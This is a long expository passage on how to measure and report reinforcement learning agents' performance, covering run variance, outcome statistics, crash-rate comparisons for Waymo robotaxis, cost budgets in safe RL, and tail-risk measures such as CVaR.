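Current practice is much closer to five runs. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, uses five runs and an interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, and describes this as the community-accepted way to get statistically significant results. The method of averaging has clearly caught on since 2021, but the number of runs has barely changed. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how extra runs narrow the 95% interval, which extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. At three runs, the ranking of the methods was still unclear. The benchmark's main results use ten runs, which leaves a margin of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

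Runs can differ widely even when the interval around their average is narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood stress that the margin of error shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, while the differences between runs stay as large as ever. The standard deviation can also mislead. Suppose 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation about 367, so a plot of "mean plus or minus one standard deviation" covers 193 to 927 and leaves out every failed run. PPO's failures on the pendulum task were left out in the same way.

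One recommendation is to report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a percentage of the whole scale. On 21 simulated robot tasks, this range averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of four algorithms. However, five runs are too few to estimate a 5th percentile well.

Published results for language-model agents vary less between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained an agent for machine-learning work three times, rewarding only the final outcome. The three runs succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of the tasks, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. For models that write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 at 7 billion. One reason may be that such runs share most of their training. All three runs in *MLToolBench* started from the same already trained model, so their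 results reflect only the variation added by the last stage of training.

These small figures matter because they determine how many runs a comparison needs. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each method is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4 runs per method if the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, and about 100 if it is 5 points. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, since a measured value of 1 point is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 points.

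The test can add more noise to scores than the training does. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical training runs and attributed most of the variation on individual benchmarks to the limited number of test tasks. The runs' averages over groups of benchmarks differed by 1.6 to 2 points, well below the 5.4-point gain on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a ranking based on 36 test questions that changed when the test grew to 500.

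Variation between training runs is not always small for language models either. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy reward gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness reward gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages are 0.03 and 0.08, but a researcher who had trained only once with each reward could have found either reward ahead.

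## What is gained by reporting outcomes instead of return?

Many of these conversions become unnecessary if a tester reports outcome statistics, which measure events in ordinary units, such as collisions per kilometre, minutes per trip or the share of attempts that reach the goal. The learned car at the hidden junctions had an estimated return of −0.29, which means little without the weights used to calculate it, but anyone can understand that the car arrived in 92.6% of trials and collided in 7.3%.

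Outcome statistics also keep their meaning when the reward changes. If the designers had deducted 100 points for a crash instead of 10, the same driving would have had a return of about −6.9, but the collision rate would still have been 7.3%.

### Three rewards for one climate model

In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) ran into this problem with a very simple model of the world's climate and economy, which tracks excess carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each year an agent can halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do nothing. An episode ends well if the model approaches a state of lasting growth without excess carbon. It ends badly if carbon rises too high, output falls too low or the economy stagnates on fossil fuels.

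The original reward gave the agent points every year for its distance from the danger zone. Wolf replaced it in two of five experiments. In the first, the agent received half the usual reward in a year when it intervened, and a quarter if it used both measures at once. In the second, it got 1 for reaching the good state, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise. A successful episode returned 400 to 750 points under the original reward and 1 point under the second replacement, so Wolf couldn't compare the agents by return and instead used success rate, the share of training episodes that reached the good state.

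| Agent | Original reward | Interventions reduce reward | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 49% | 43% |
| DuelDDQN (an improved DQN) | 65% | 57% | 24% |
| A2C | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 60% | 0% | 2% |

When interventions carried a high penalty, DQN's average return fell from about 300 to about 250. The success rate shows that the agent failed more often, which the return alone can't distinguish from earning less reward for the same behaviour. PPO and A2C never succeeded, because they learned to do nothing, which yields the full reward rate in the short term.

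Which agent was best under the original reward also depends on the measure. PPO had the highest average return, about 400, but DuelDDQN had the higher success rate. Wolf attributes this to the success rate covering all of training, which lowers the score of an agent that learns slowly.

This effect can be large because every agent trained for 500,000 steps and failed episodes are often much shorter than successful ones. An agent might fail every 20 steps for the first tenth of its training and then succeed every time, taking 600 steps per episode. It would have 2,500 failures and 750 successes, a success rate of 23%, although it would pass every test after training.

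An outcome that is good to report can be a poor reward to train on. In the last column, the reward is almost the same as the success rate, yet all four agents succeeded less often with it than with the original reward. They received no guidance until the episode ended, and Wolf hadn't retuned their learning settings for the new reward.

The success rate also doesn't measure constant intervention, which the second reward was meant to discourage. An agent that holds back growth for decades counts the same as one that intervenes briefly and then leaves the economy alone. Counting the years with an intervention would have shown the difference.

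### Asking why each objective matters

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to avoid such gaps when choosing the terms of a reward. Most of it works equally well for choosing statistics.

The designer lists everything the agent should do and asks why each item matters. In driving, avoiding traffic and roadworks saves time, avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes saves money, and driving safely and smoothly prevents collisions and discomfort. Repeating the question until no deeper reason appears leaves four fundamental objectives: less time, lower cost, fewer collisions and less discomfort. Asking the same question would remove many of the hints in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, exists only because lane changes sometimes lead to crashes.

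The answers depend on whom the designer asks. Apart from collisions, these four objectives mainly concern the passenger or whoever pays for the trip. Knox and colleagues include obeying the law, pollution, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. A car that hesitates in a junction may delay its own passenger by ten seconds and the cars queued behind it by several minutes in total, but the results will include the queue's delay only if someone thought to measure it.

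The designer then finds a way to measure each objective. Shi and Knox suggest the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars and a passenger's satisfaction rating. If an objective has no obvious measure, they advise splitting it into more concrete parts.

The list may now contain duplicates, which Shi and Knox remove by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose the cost of a taxi trip depends only on the driver's wages and the fuel, so that trip time and distance determine it. Recording time and distance then "covers" the cost. More generally, a set of measurements covers an outcome if every causal path to that outcome passes through something in the set.

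Each measurement takes some effort, and the aim is to cover everything on the list with the least total effort. If recording time or distance takes 1 unit of effort and working out the cost of a trip takes 3, time and distance together take 2 units, while time and trip cost take 4, so the designer should drop trip cost. For larger diagrams, Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut that splits a network in two, which standard algorithms do quickly.

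This last step is riskier for a published evaluation than for a reward. It assumes the diagram contains every cause. If the diagram showed only speed and following distance as causes of collisions, a tester who recorded those two and stopped counting crashes would miss a crash caused by a lorry running a red light. Readers also care more about crashes than about following distances. The diagram is useful for spotting double counting, but testers should keep the final outcome whenever they can count it.

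### A hard stop that scores worse than a collision

Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car can record both on every trip, and a violent crash produces an obvious spike, but these measures fail for some of the most important collisions.

Suppose a two-tonne car travelling at 36 km/h hits a pedestrian who weighs 70 kg. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by only about 0.34 m/s. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the average deceleration is 3.4 m/s². An emergency stop that saves the pedestrian can reach 8 m/s², so judging danger by deceleration would make the stop look more dangerous than the collision.

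Peak acceleration also doesn't distinguish a trip with three equally hard bumps from a trip with one. And because hard braking is unpleasant, the measure overlaps with passenger discomfort, which was supposed to be a separate objective. The suggestion is only a brief illustration in a paper about method, and Shi and Knox recommend using several measures where an agent could exploit one. For collisions, though, the obvious choice is to count them and record who was hurt and how badly.

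### From disengagements to crashes

For years, the best-known public statistic on self-driving cars was miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California requires companies to report disengagements every year. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000.

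Baidu's apparent lead was based on only six disengagements, too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% interval for its result runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement.

More data would not have made the comparison fair, because companies chose their own test roads and had some discretion over which takeovers to report. Quiet suburban streets produce fewer takeovers than a city centre. The software also looks better when test drivers wait longer before taking over, which puts people at greater risk. The statistic loses most of its meaning once a company removes the test driver.

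Miles per event is also an awkward unit, because equal increases in it don't mean equal reductions in events. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over a given distance, but an equal increase from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter. Waymo cites a checklist for this kind of research that recommends crashes per mile instead.

Driverless cars have now travelled far enough for researchers to count crashes directly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company publishes these rates per million miles:

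| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

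Readers need to know how Waymo made the comparison, but not what reward or cost function it used in developing its software. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports that companies must send to the federal road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

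The method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The same pattern appears in Waymo's newest figures. Its cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected.

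### Which human drivers?

Crash records are more complete for robotaxis than for human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight, while people fail to report about a third of crashes with injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

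In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, adjusted the robotaxi data instead. They collected reports on 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property. For the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and only 22% definitely or possibly met that standard.

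TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This probably explains much of the smaller improvement in rear-end crashes in Waymo's own data.

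Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging the reports this way is subjective. Results also varied between cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the human baseline may also explain part of the gap. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are police-reportable may have affected the 35% figure. If the police in a city record few minor crashes, its human drivers will seem safer than they are.

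A percentage reduction can also change even if the cars' driving does not. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars have 0.67 and 0.56. The company could therefore improve its overall percentage by driving a larger share of its miles in San Francisco. The overall human baseline also fell from 3.91 to 3.77 between releases three months apart.

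Average human driving may be too easy a standard, as Streetsblog's title implies, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data allow a slightly stricter test. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The comparison with the newest vehicles sets a higher standard for the vehicle but not necessarily for the driver, since people also drink and drive in new cars.

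Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and may partly explain the lower injury rates. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag deployment rates are also much lower. Deaths remain an open question because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report them separately.

These disputes concern one company because its competitors publish little or no mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which covers every company but can't show how often any of them crash.

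### A budget for harm

Crash statistics collected after training don't influence what the agent learns. If harm should count during training, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, and the harm then disappears into the total. The alternative is for the environment to return two numbers at each step, a reward and a cost. The episodic cost is the sum of the costs in one episode, and it stays separate from the return:

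C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The designer then sets a budget d and looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[G(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent in its environment. If each unit of cost instead carried a fixed penalty λ, the agent would maximise E[G(τ)] − λE[C(τ)].

Suppose one delivery robot earns 20 points per episode before penalties and bumps into things 10 times, while another earns 26 points and bumps into things 70 times. With a penalty of 0.1 per bump, both score 19. Under a limit of 25 bumps per episode, only the first robot is acceptable. In the junction study, a limit of one collision per hundred trials would have ruled out the learned car, however much time it saved.

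A fixed penalty also allows more harm when the rewards grow. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10√c points if it accepts c bumps per episode, so each extra bump earns less than the one before. With a penalty of 1 point per bump, its score is 10√c − c, which is highest at 25 bumps. If the company doubles the reward for deliveries but leaves the penalty at 1, the score becomes 20√c − c, which is highest at 100 bumps.

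With a budget of 25, the robot would have stayed at 25 bumps. A penalty of 2 would have had the same effect, so a budget doesn't necessarily lead to different behaviour. But with a budget, the designer states the acceptable amount of harm directly instead of guessing the penalty that will produce it. Many training methods find that penalty automatically by raising λ when the average harm exceeds the budget and lowering it when the average falls below.

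OpenAI made this a common way to test agents when it released Safety Gym in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The environment reports cost separately from reward, and the standard limit on cost is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Ordinary algorithms such as PPO earned high returns but went far over the limit, so a table of returns alone would have ranked them near the top. OpenAI also reported the average cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns in the real world causes harm while it is still learning to be safe.

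Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, came from researchers at Peking University in 2023. It keeps the separate cost signal and adds tasks with camera images and tasks with several agents.

Someone still has to choose the budget, and 25 isn't based on any safety standard, but people can at least debate that number without knowing the reward. Separate costs can also repeat the problems of a single return on a smaller scale. In Safety Gym's standard setting, a dangerous step adds 1 to the cost whether the robot enters one hazard or touches several objects at once. Because the limit applies to an average, many harmless episodes can offset a few terrible ones.

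### What the counts leave out

Careful reporting of some outcomes doesn't reveal the ones nobody records. Police data include only vehicles that were hit, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a tree, that crash won't count toward Waymo's crash rate, and neither will a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without a collision.

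Watching the agent can reveal problems that nobody thought to count. Nkhumise (2026), in *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, considers watching essential because a high cumulative reward doesn't always mean that an agent behaves as intended. This is practical for a robot arm in a laboratory, but not for 271 million miles of driving.

Whoever publishes the statistics also chooses which ones to feature. In June 2025, Waymo changed its safety page to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable because severe crashes matter most and are less likely to go unreported, but they are also where its cars have the greatest advantage. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. Waymo still offers figures on minor crashes as downloads, but most people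 will see only the main page.

Researchers who compare algorithms have even more freedom, because they often define their own statistics. Patterson and colleagues give the example of stability, which a researcher might measure by counting how often an agent falls below a certain score after first reaching it. An agent that reaches the score once by luck, early in training, will then look unstable. Requiring three good results in a row helps, but three is arbitrary, and another choice might favour a different algorithm. Patterson and colleagues recommend exploring many measures at first, then settling on one and running the final comparison on additional or different tasks. They warn against searching for the measure on which one's own algorithm wins.

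Even a well-chosen statistic can become less informative once people have a reason to improve it. A company can lower its crash rate per mile by adding easy miles. Waymo adjusts the human baseline for location but not for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so an operator could improve its results by moving more of its driving into the daytime, without making its cars safer.

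Shi and Knox's remedy is to use several measures, so that the only way to do well on all of them is to do what the designer wants. For this to work, the measures must have different weaknesses. Extra easy miles, for example, would lower injuries per mile, airbag deployments per mile and serious crashes per mile all at once, so these three measures are not separate checks.

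## How different can two agents with the same average return be?

An average return can hide a few terrible episodes. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. Under policy A, it makes a perfect breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the others, about once a week. Under policy B, it makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Suppose a perfect breakfast returns 100, burnt eggs return 0 and B's breakfast returns 85. Both policies have an expected return of 85, but most people would probably prefer B.

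The two policies differ in their return distribution, the full spread of returns that a policy produces over repeated episodes. Some ways of summarising this distribution give the same result for A and B.

### Measures that ignore the burnt eggs

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
| Standard deviation | 35.7 | 0 |
| Median | 100 | 85 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
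| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 85 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | 85 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 25 | 85 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For A, that is √(0.85 × 15² + 0.15 × 85²), or about 35.7.

A few outliers can distort a standard deviation, so researchers often prefer robust measures. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The lowest 15% of A's returns are 0 and the rest are 100, so both percentiles are 100 and the range is 0. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median. A's median is 100 and most of its returns are 100, so this is also 0, and A looks as consistent as B by both measures.

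Some measures of spread can miss even frequent failures. The interquartile range is 0 when the robot burns the eggs on 24% of mornings, but 100 when it burns them on 26%. The median absolute deviation would be 0 even at a failure rate of 60%, because the median would then be 0 and most returns would equal it.

Real returns vary more smoothly, but the problem remains. Suppose A's good breakfasts score anywhere from 95 to 105 and B's breakfasts score anywhere from 80 to 90, with all scores in each range equally likely. The median absolute deviation is then about 2.9 for A and 2.5 for B, so A's weekly plate of burnt eggs raises the figure by only 0.4.

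*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* pairs the interquartile range with a second measure for this reason. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst given share of episodes. With 100 test episodes and a share of 10%, a tester sorts the returns and averages the lowest ten. In general,

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(u) du

where α is the share and Q(u) is the return at quantile u, so that Q(0.1) is the 10th percentile. A share of 100% gives the ordinary mean, and a share close to 0 gives the worst case. In between, A's CVaR climbs from 0 for the worst 15% to 25 for the worst 20% and 70 for the worst half.

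*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* uses a simpler definition, the average of all returns at or below the chosen percentile. This can give the wrong result when many returns are equal. A's 20th percentile is 100, so the average includes all its episodes and comes to 85 instead of 25.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), for example, pairs interquartile ranges for the variation between training runs with CVaR for repeated episodes of each finished policy.

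### Subtracting the spread from the mean

Flageat and colleagues recommend replacing the expected return with a lower confidence bound:

LCB = mean − α × spread

Here α is a weight that the user chooses after testing, according to how much they value consistency. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary mean. This α is unrelated to the α in CVaR.

They tried this on two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a two-legged HalfCheetah, with five kinds of random disturbance. They compared SAC and TD3, two popular algorithms, with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy's parameters and move towards the changes that raise the episode's return. The fourth algorithm was a version of evolution strategies that also rewarded a low standard deviation. They trained ten policies with each algorithm and ran every policy for 256 episodes.

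On Ant with random starting positions, SAC had a mean return of about 7,269, compared with 5,156 for the consistency-seeking algorithm. Penalizing spread with a weight (α) of 2,000 reversed the order, with scores of 3,646 for SAC and 4,865 for the other algorithm. But that weight means giving up 2,000 points of return to remove one point of spread, and SAC's median absolute deviation was only 1.7, which is trivial for a robot that scores over 7,000. The case for consistency is stronger when noise affects the robot's actions. SAC's deviation was then 119, compared with 0.55 for the other algorithm, and the order reverses at a weight of about 17.

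The pattern was less clear on HalfCheetah, where ordinary evolution strategies had a larger deviation than TD3 under four of the five disturbances.

Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation as their main measure of spread, but it fails to distinguish the two policies in their own breakfast example. With the returns in the table, both policies score 85 − α × 0 = 85, whatever the value of α. They also recommend replacing the mean with the median when there are few test episodes, which would give A a score of 100 and B a score of 85. With the standard deviation, which they report in an appendix, A scores 49.3 at α = 1 and B still scores 85.

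Any penalty on spread also has a more basic flaw, because unusually good results increase spread too. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller costs less under one disturbance and the same under the others. Yet its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum would choose the second. The lower confidence bound at α = 1 also favours the second, with either the standard deviation or the median absolute deviation.

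### How large a deposit?

Majumdar and Pavone look for measures that avoid such mistakes. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The size of the deposit measures the risk, and they propose six conditions for it. For example, a robot that costs less than another in every outcome must never need a larger deposit, and two robots together must never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.

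CVaR, the plain average and the worst case all meet the six conditions, and every measure that meets them is a weighted average of CVaRs for different shares. Mean plus variance fails four of the six, including the rule that if one robot costs less than another whatever happens, it must never need a larger deposit.

A single percentile fails the condition about two robots, and it also ignores how bad the worst results are. Suppose one controller incurs a penalty of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another incurs a penalty of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. If we exclude the worst 30% of cases, the highest remaining penalty is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks slightly better. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced a percentile measure of this kind with CVaR in its guidelines for assessing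 market risk.

Judging agents by their worst possible return favors too much caution. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car that had to rule out any chance of a crash would never leave the garage.

### Within budget on average

Safe reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the worst 10% of its episodes average 100.

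To see how often this happens, they tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with the usual budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. All five algorithms appear in the results for PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards:

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Worst 10% ÷ budget |
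|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |

On two harder tasks, the worst 10% cost between 9.8 and 18.2 times the budget.

Only CPO really fits the paper's title. The other four algorithms also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean cost alone would have been enough to detect their failures. CPO met the budget on average but was 5.6 times over it in its worst episodes. Its return was only 2.9, while three of the others earned about 25. The other hidden failures in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results also came with low returns. On a box-pushing task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, a worst-decile cost of 76, and a return of about 0.

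They then tried to bring the worst episodes within budget. Some agents could see their remaining budget, and others avoided situations that they predicted would lead to a violation. A third group faced a penalty that rose with the cost of the ten most recent episodes, and a fourth predicted the worst likely costs of each action. Across 38 training runs on two tasks, tighter constraints pushed the return towards zero without making the worst episodes safe. On PointGoal1, the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130.

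Simulated running and walking robots gave much better results. Here the cost is the number of steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, kept the worst 10% within budget in every training run on three of the four robots, and in four runs out of five on the other. On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,868 points with no violations at all. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255, but its worst episodes had an average cost of 597. (SAC-Lagrangian's return varied so much between its three runs that the difference of 387 points is a poor estimate of what safety costs.)

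OQ-SAC penalises the predicted worst costs of an action. Tetteh and Fleming also tried a version that penalised only the average predicted cost, and it too kept the worst episodes within budget on both robots where they tried it. On the one-legged Hopper, it earned more than the original, 1,246 points compared with 877. In single runs on the same two robots, SAC-Lagrangian also kept its worst episodes within budget when Tetteh and Fleming lowered its target for average cost from 25 to 10 or 5. Training on an average can therefore produce a policy with safe worst episodes, but a tester has to measure those episodes to know whether it did.

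Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its worst costs without losing return only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and productive. This explanation fits all eight tasks, but the successes and failures split exactly between running or walking robots and navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the results.

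The share of safe episodes also doesn't show how bad the worst ones are. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, a policy trained with one hazard stayed within budget in 90% of episodes, and its worst 10% had an average cost of 41. A policy trained with two hazards stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but its worst 10% had an average cost of 116. The 6% of episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177.

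### When the rare results are good

Rare successes or failures can raise or lower an average. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as traders of stock options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a set date. An option buyer often loses the whole price paid but sometimes gains many times that amount.

In one task, eight models traded options on the day the options expired, in 102 sessions replayed from 2025. Three models had a positive mean return, but all eight had a negative median. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean of +0.14% per session and a median of −3.20%, and it made money in only a third of its sessions. Its returns add up to about 14 percentage points. Its ten best sessions gained at least 9.8% each, or at least 98 points in total, so the other 92 must have had a net loss of at least 84 points.

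The other task was trading around companies' earnings announcements. All eight medians were again negative, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had a positive mean. Luo and colleagues counted 38 extreme gains and five extreme losses over both tasks, but none of the extreme gains were in GPT-5.6-Terra's earnings trades. Its positive mean came from moderate gains that outweighed more frequent losses.

Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the mean is the wrong summary for these returns seems too strong. The mean determines the total profit of someone who makes many small trades of equal size, so a strategy that loses on most days can still be profitable. But these means are uncertain because they depend on so few sessions. The 95% interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from −1.20% to +1.58%, and every model's interval on the same-day task includes zero. None of the three positive means stayed positive when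 Luo and colleagues used more realistic trading costs.

The median would be a poor replacement for the mean. It makes the breakfast robot's policy A look better than it is, because the failures are rare, and it would make a profitable trader with rare large gains look worse. Publishing both measures at least alerts readers to something unusual in one of the tails.

Some users care mainly about the best results. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) considers models that can make many attempts, from which the user keeps the best. If the breakfast robot could cook three times and serve only the best plate, policy A would fail only when all three attempts failed. Its average would be 100 × (1 − 0.15³) ≈ 99.7, while B's would still be 85.

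One training method gives extra weight to rare, high-reward attempts. When the task was to make programs run faster, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast. Models trained with two standard methods that maximise average reward ended up copying the program they were given.

### What caution costs in orbit

Avoiding rare failures usually means giving up some average return. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) measures how much in a simulation where a spacecraft has 25 days to inspect up to four targets, each worth 1 to 4 points. Some targets are risky to approach, for instance because they are tumbling. Inspecting a risky target earns 2.5 extra points if it succeeds, but 15% of these inspections fail and lose 8 points.

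For a target worth 2.5 points, the expected return of a risky inspection is 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 8 = 3.05. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore favour the risky target over a safe one with the same value. Abdin's agents instead chose the target with the highest predicted mean − λ × variance, where a larger λ means more caution. He tested them on 4,000 simulated missions:

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 10th percentile | Missions with a negative return |
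|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent has a lower average return than one that chooses targets at random, but it has the fewest failed missions and by far the best 10th-percentile return.

Based on the table, the most cautious agent would have 54 fewer losses than the risk-neutral one over 1,000 missions and earn 2,300 fewer points. It therefore gives up about 43 points for each loss it avoids, nearly as much as five average missions earn. This is a net figure, because the mean already includes the points lost in failed inspections. An operator might accept this trade if a failure could destroy the spacecraft, but then the penalty of 8 points was probably too small.

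Even the mean and variance together don't determine how often a mission fails. With so few targets, Abdin could check every order of visits and find the highest mean return for each level of variance. At a variance of about 20, the best orders earned slightly more on average than the cautious agent, but 11.6% of their missions made a loss, compared with 7.5% of the cautious agent's. The total variance includes differences in return between missions with valuable targets and missions with poor ones, so a planner can reduce it by making these returns more alike, without preventing failures.

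### Learning a distribution and reporting one

Abdin's agents use distributional reinforcement learning, whose modern form began with *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). A distributional agent predicts the range of returns that could follow each action and how likely they are, while its ordinary counterpart predicts only the average return.

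Predicting the distribution of returns doesn't make an agent cautious. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that DQN and its distributional version both aim to maximise expected return. The prediction improves learning mainly because it gives the agent more detailed feedback. An agent could predict the burnt eggs perfectly and still have no preference between policies A and B. Abdin's agents avoid risk only because he added the variance penalty.

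The distribution of returns an agent learns also can't replace a measured one, because the agent usually predicts discounted returns from its current situation onwards, while a tester records the undiscounted totals of complete episodes.

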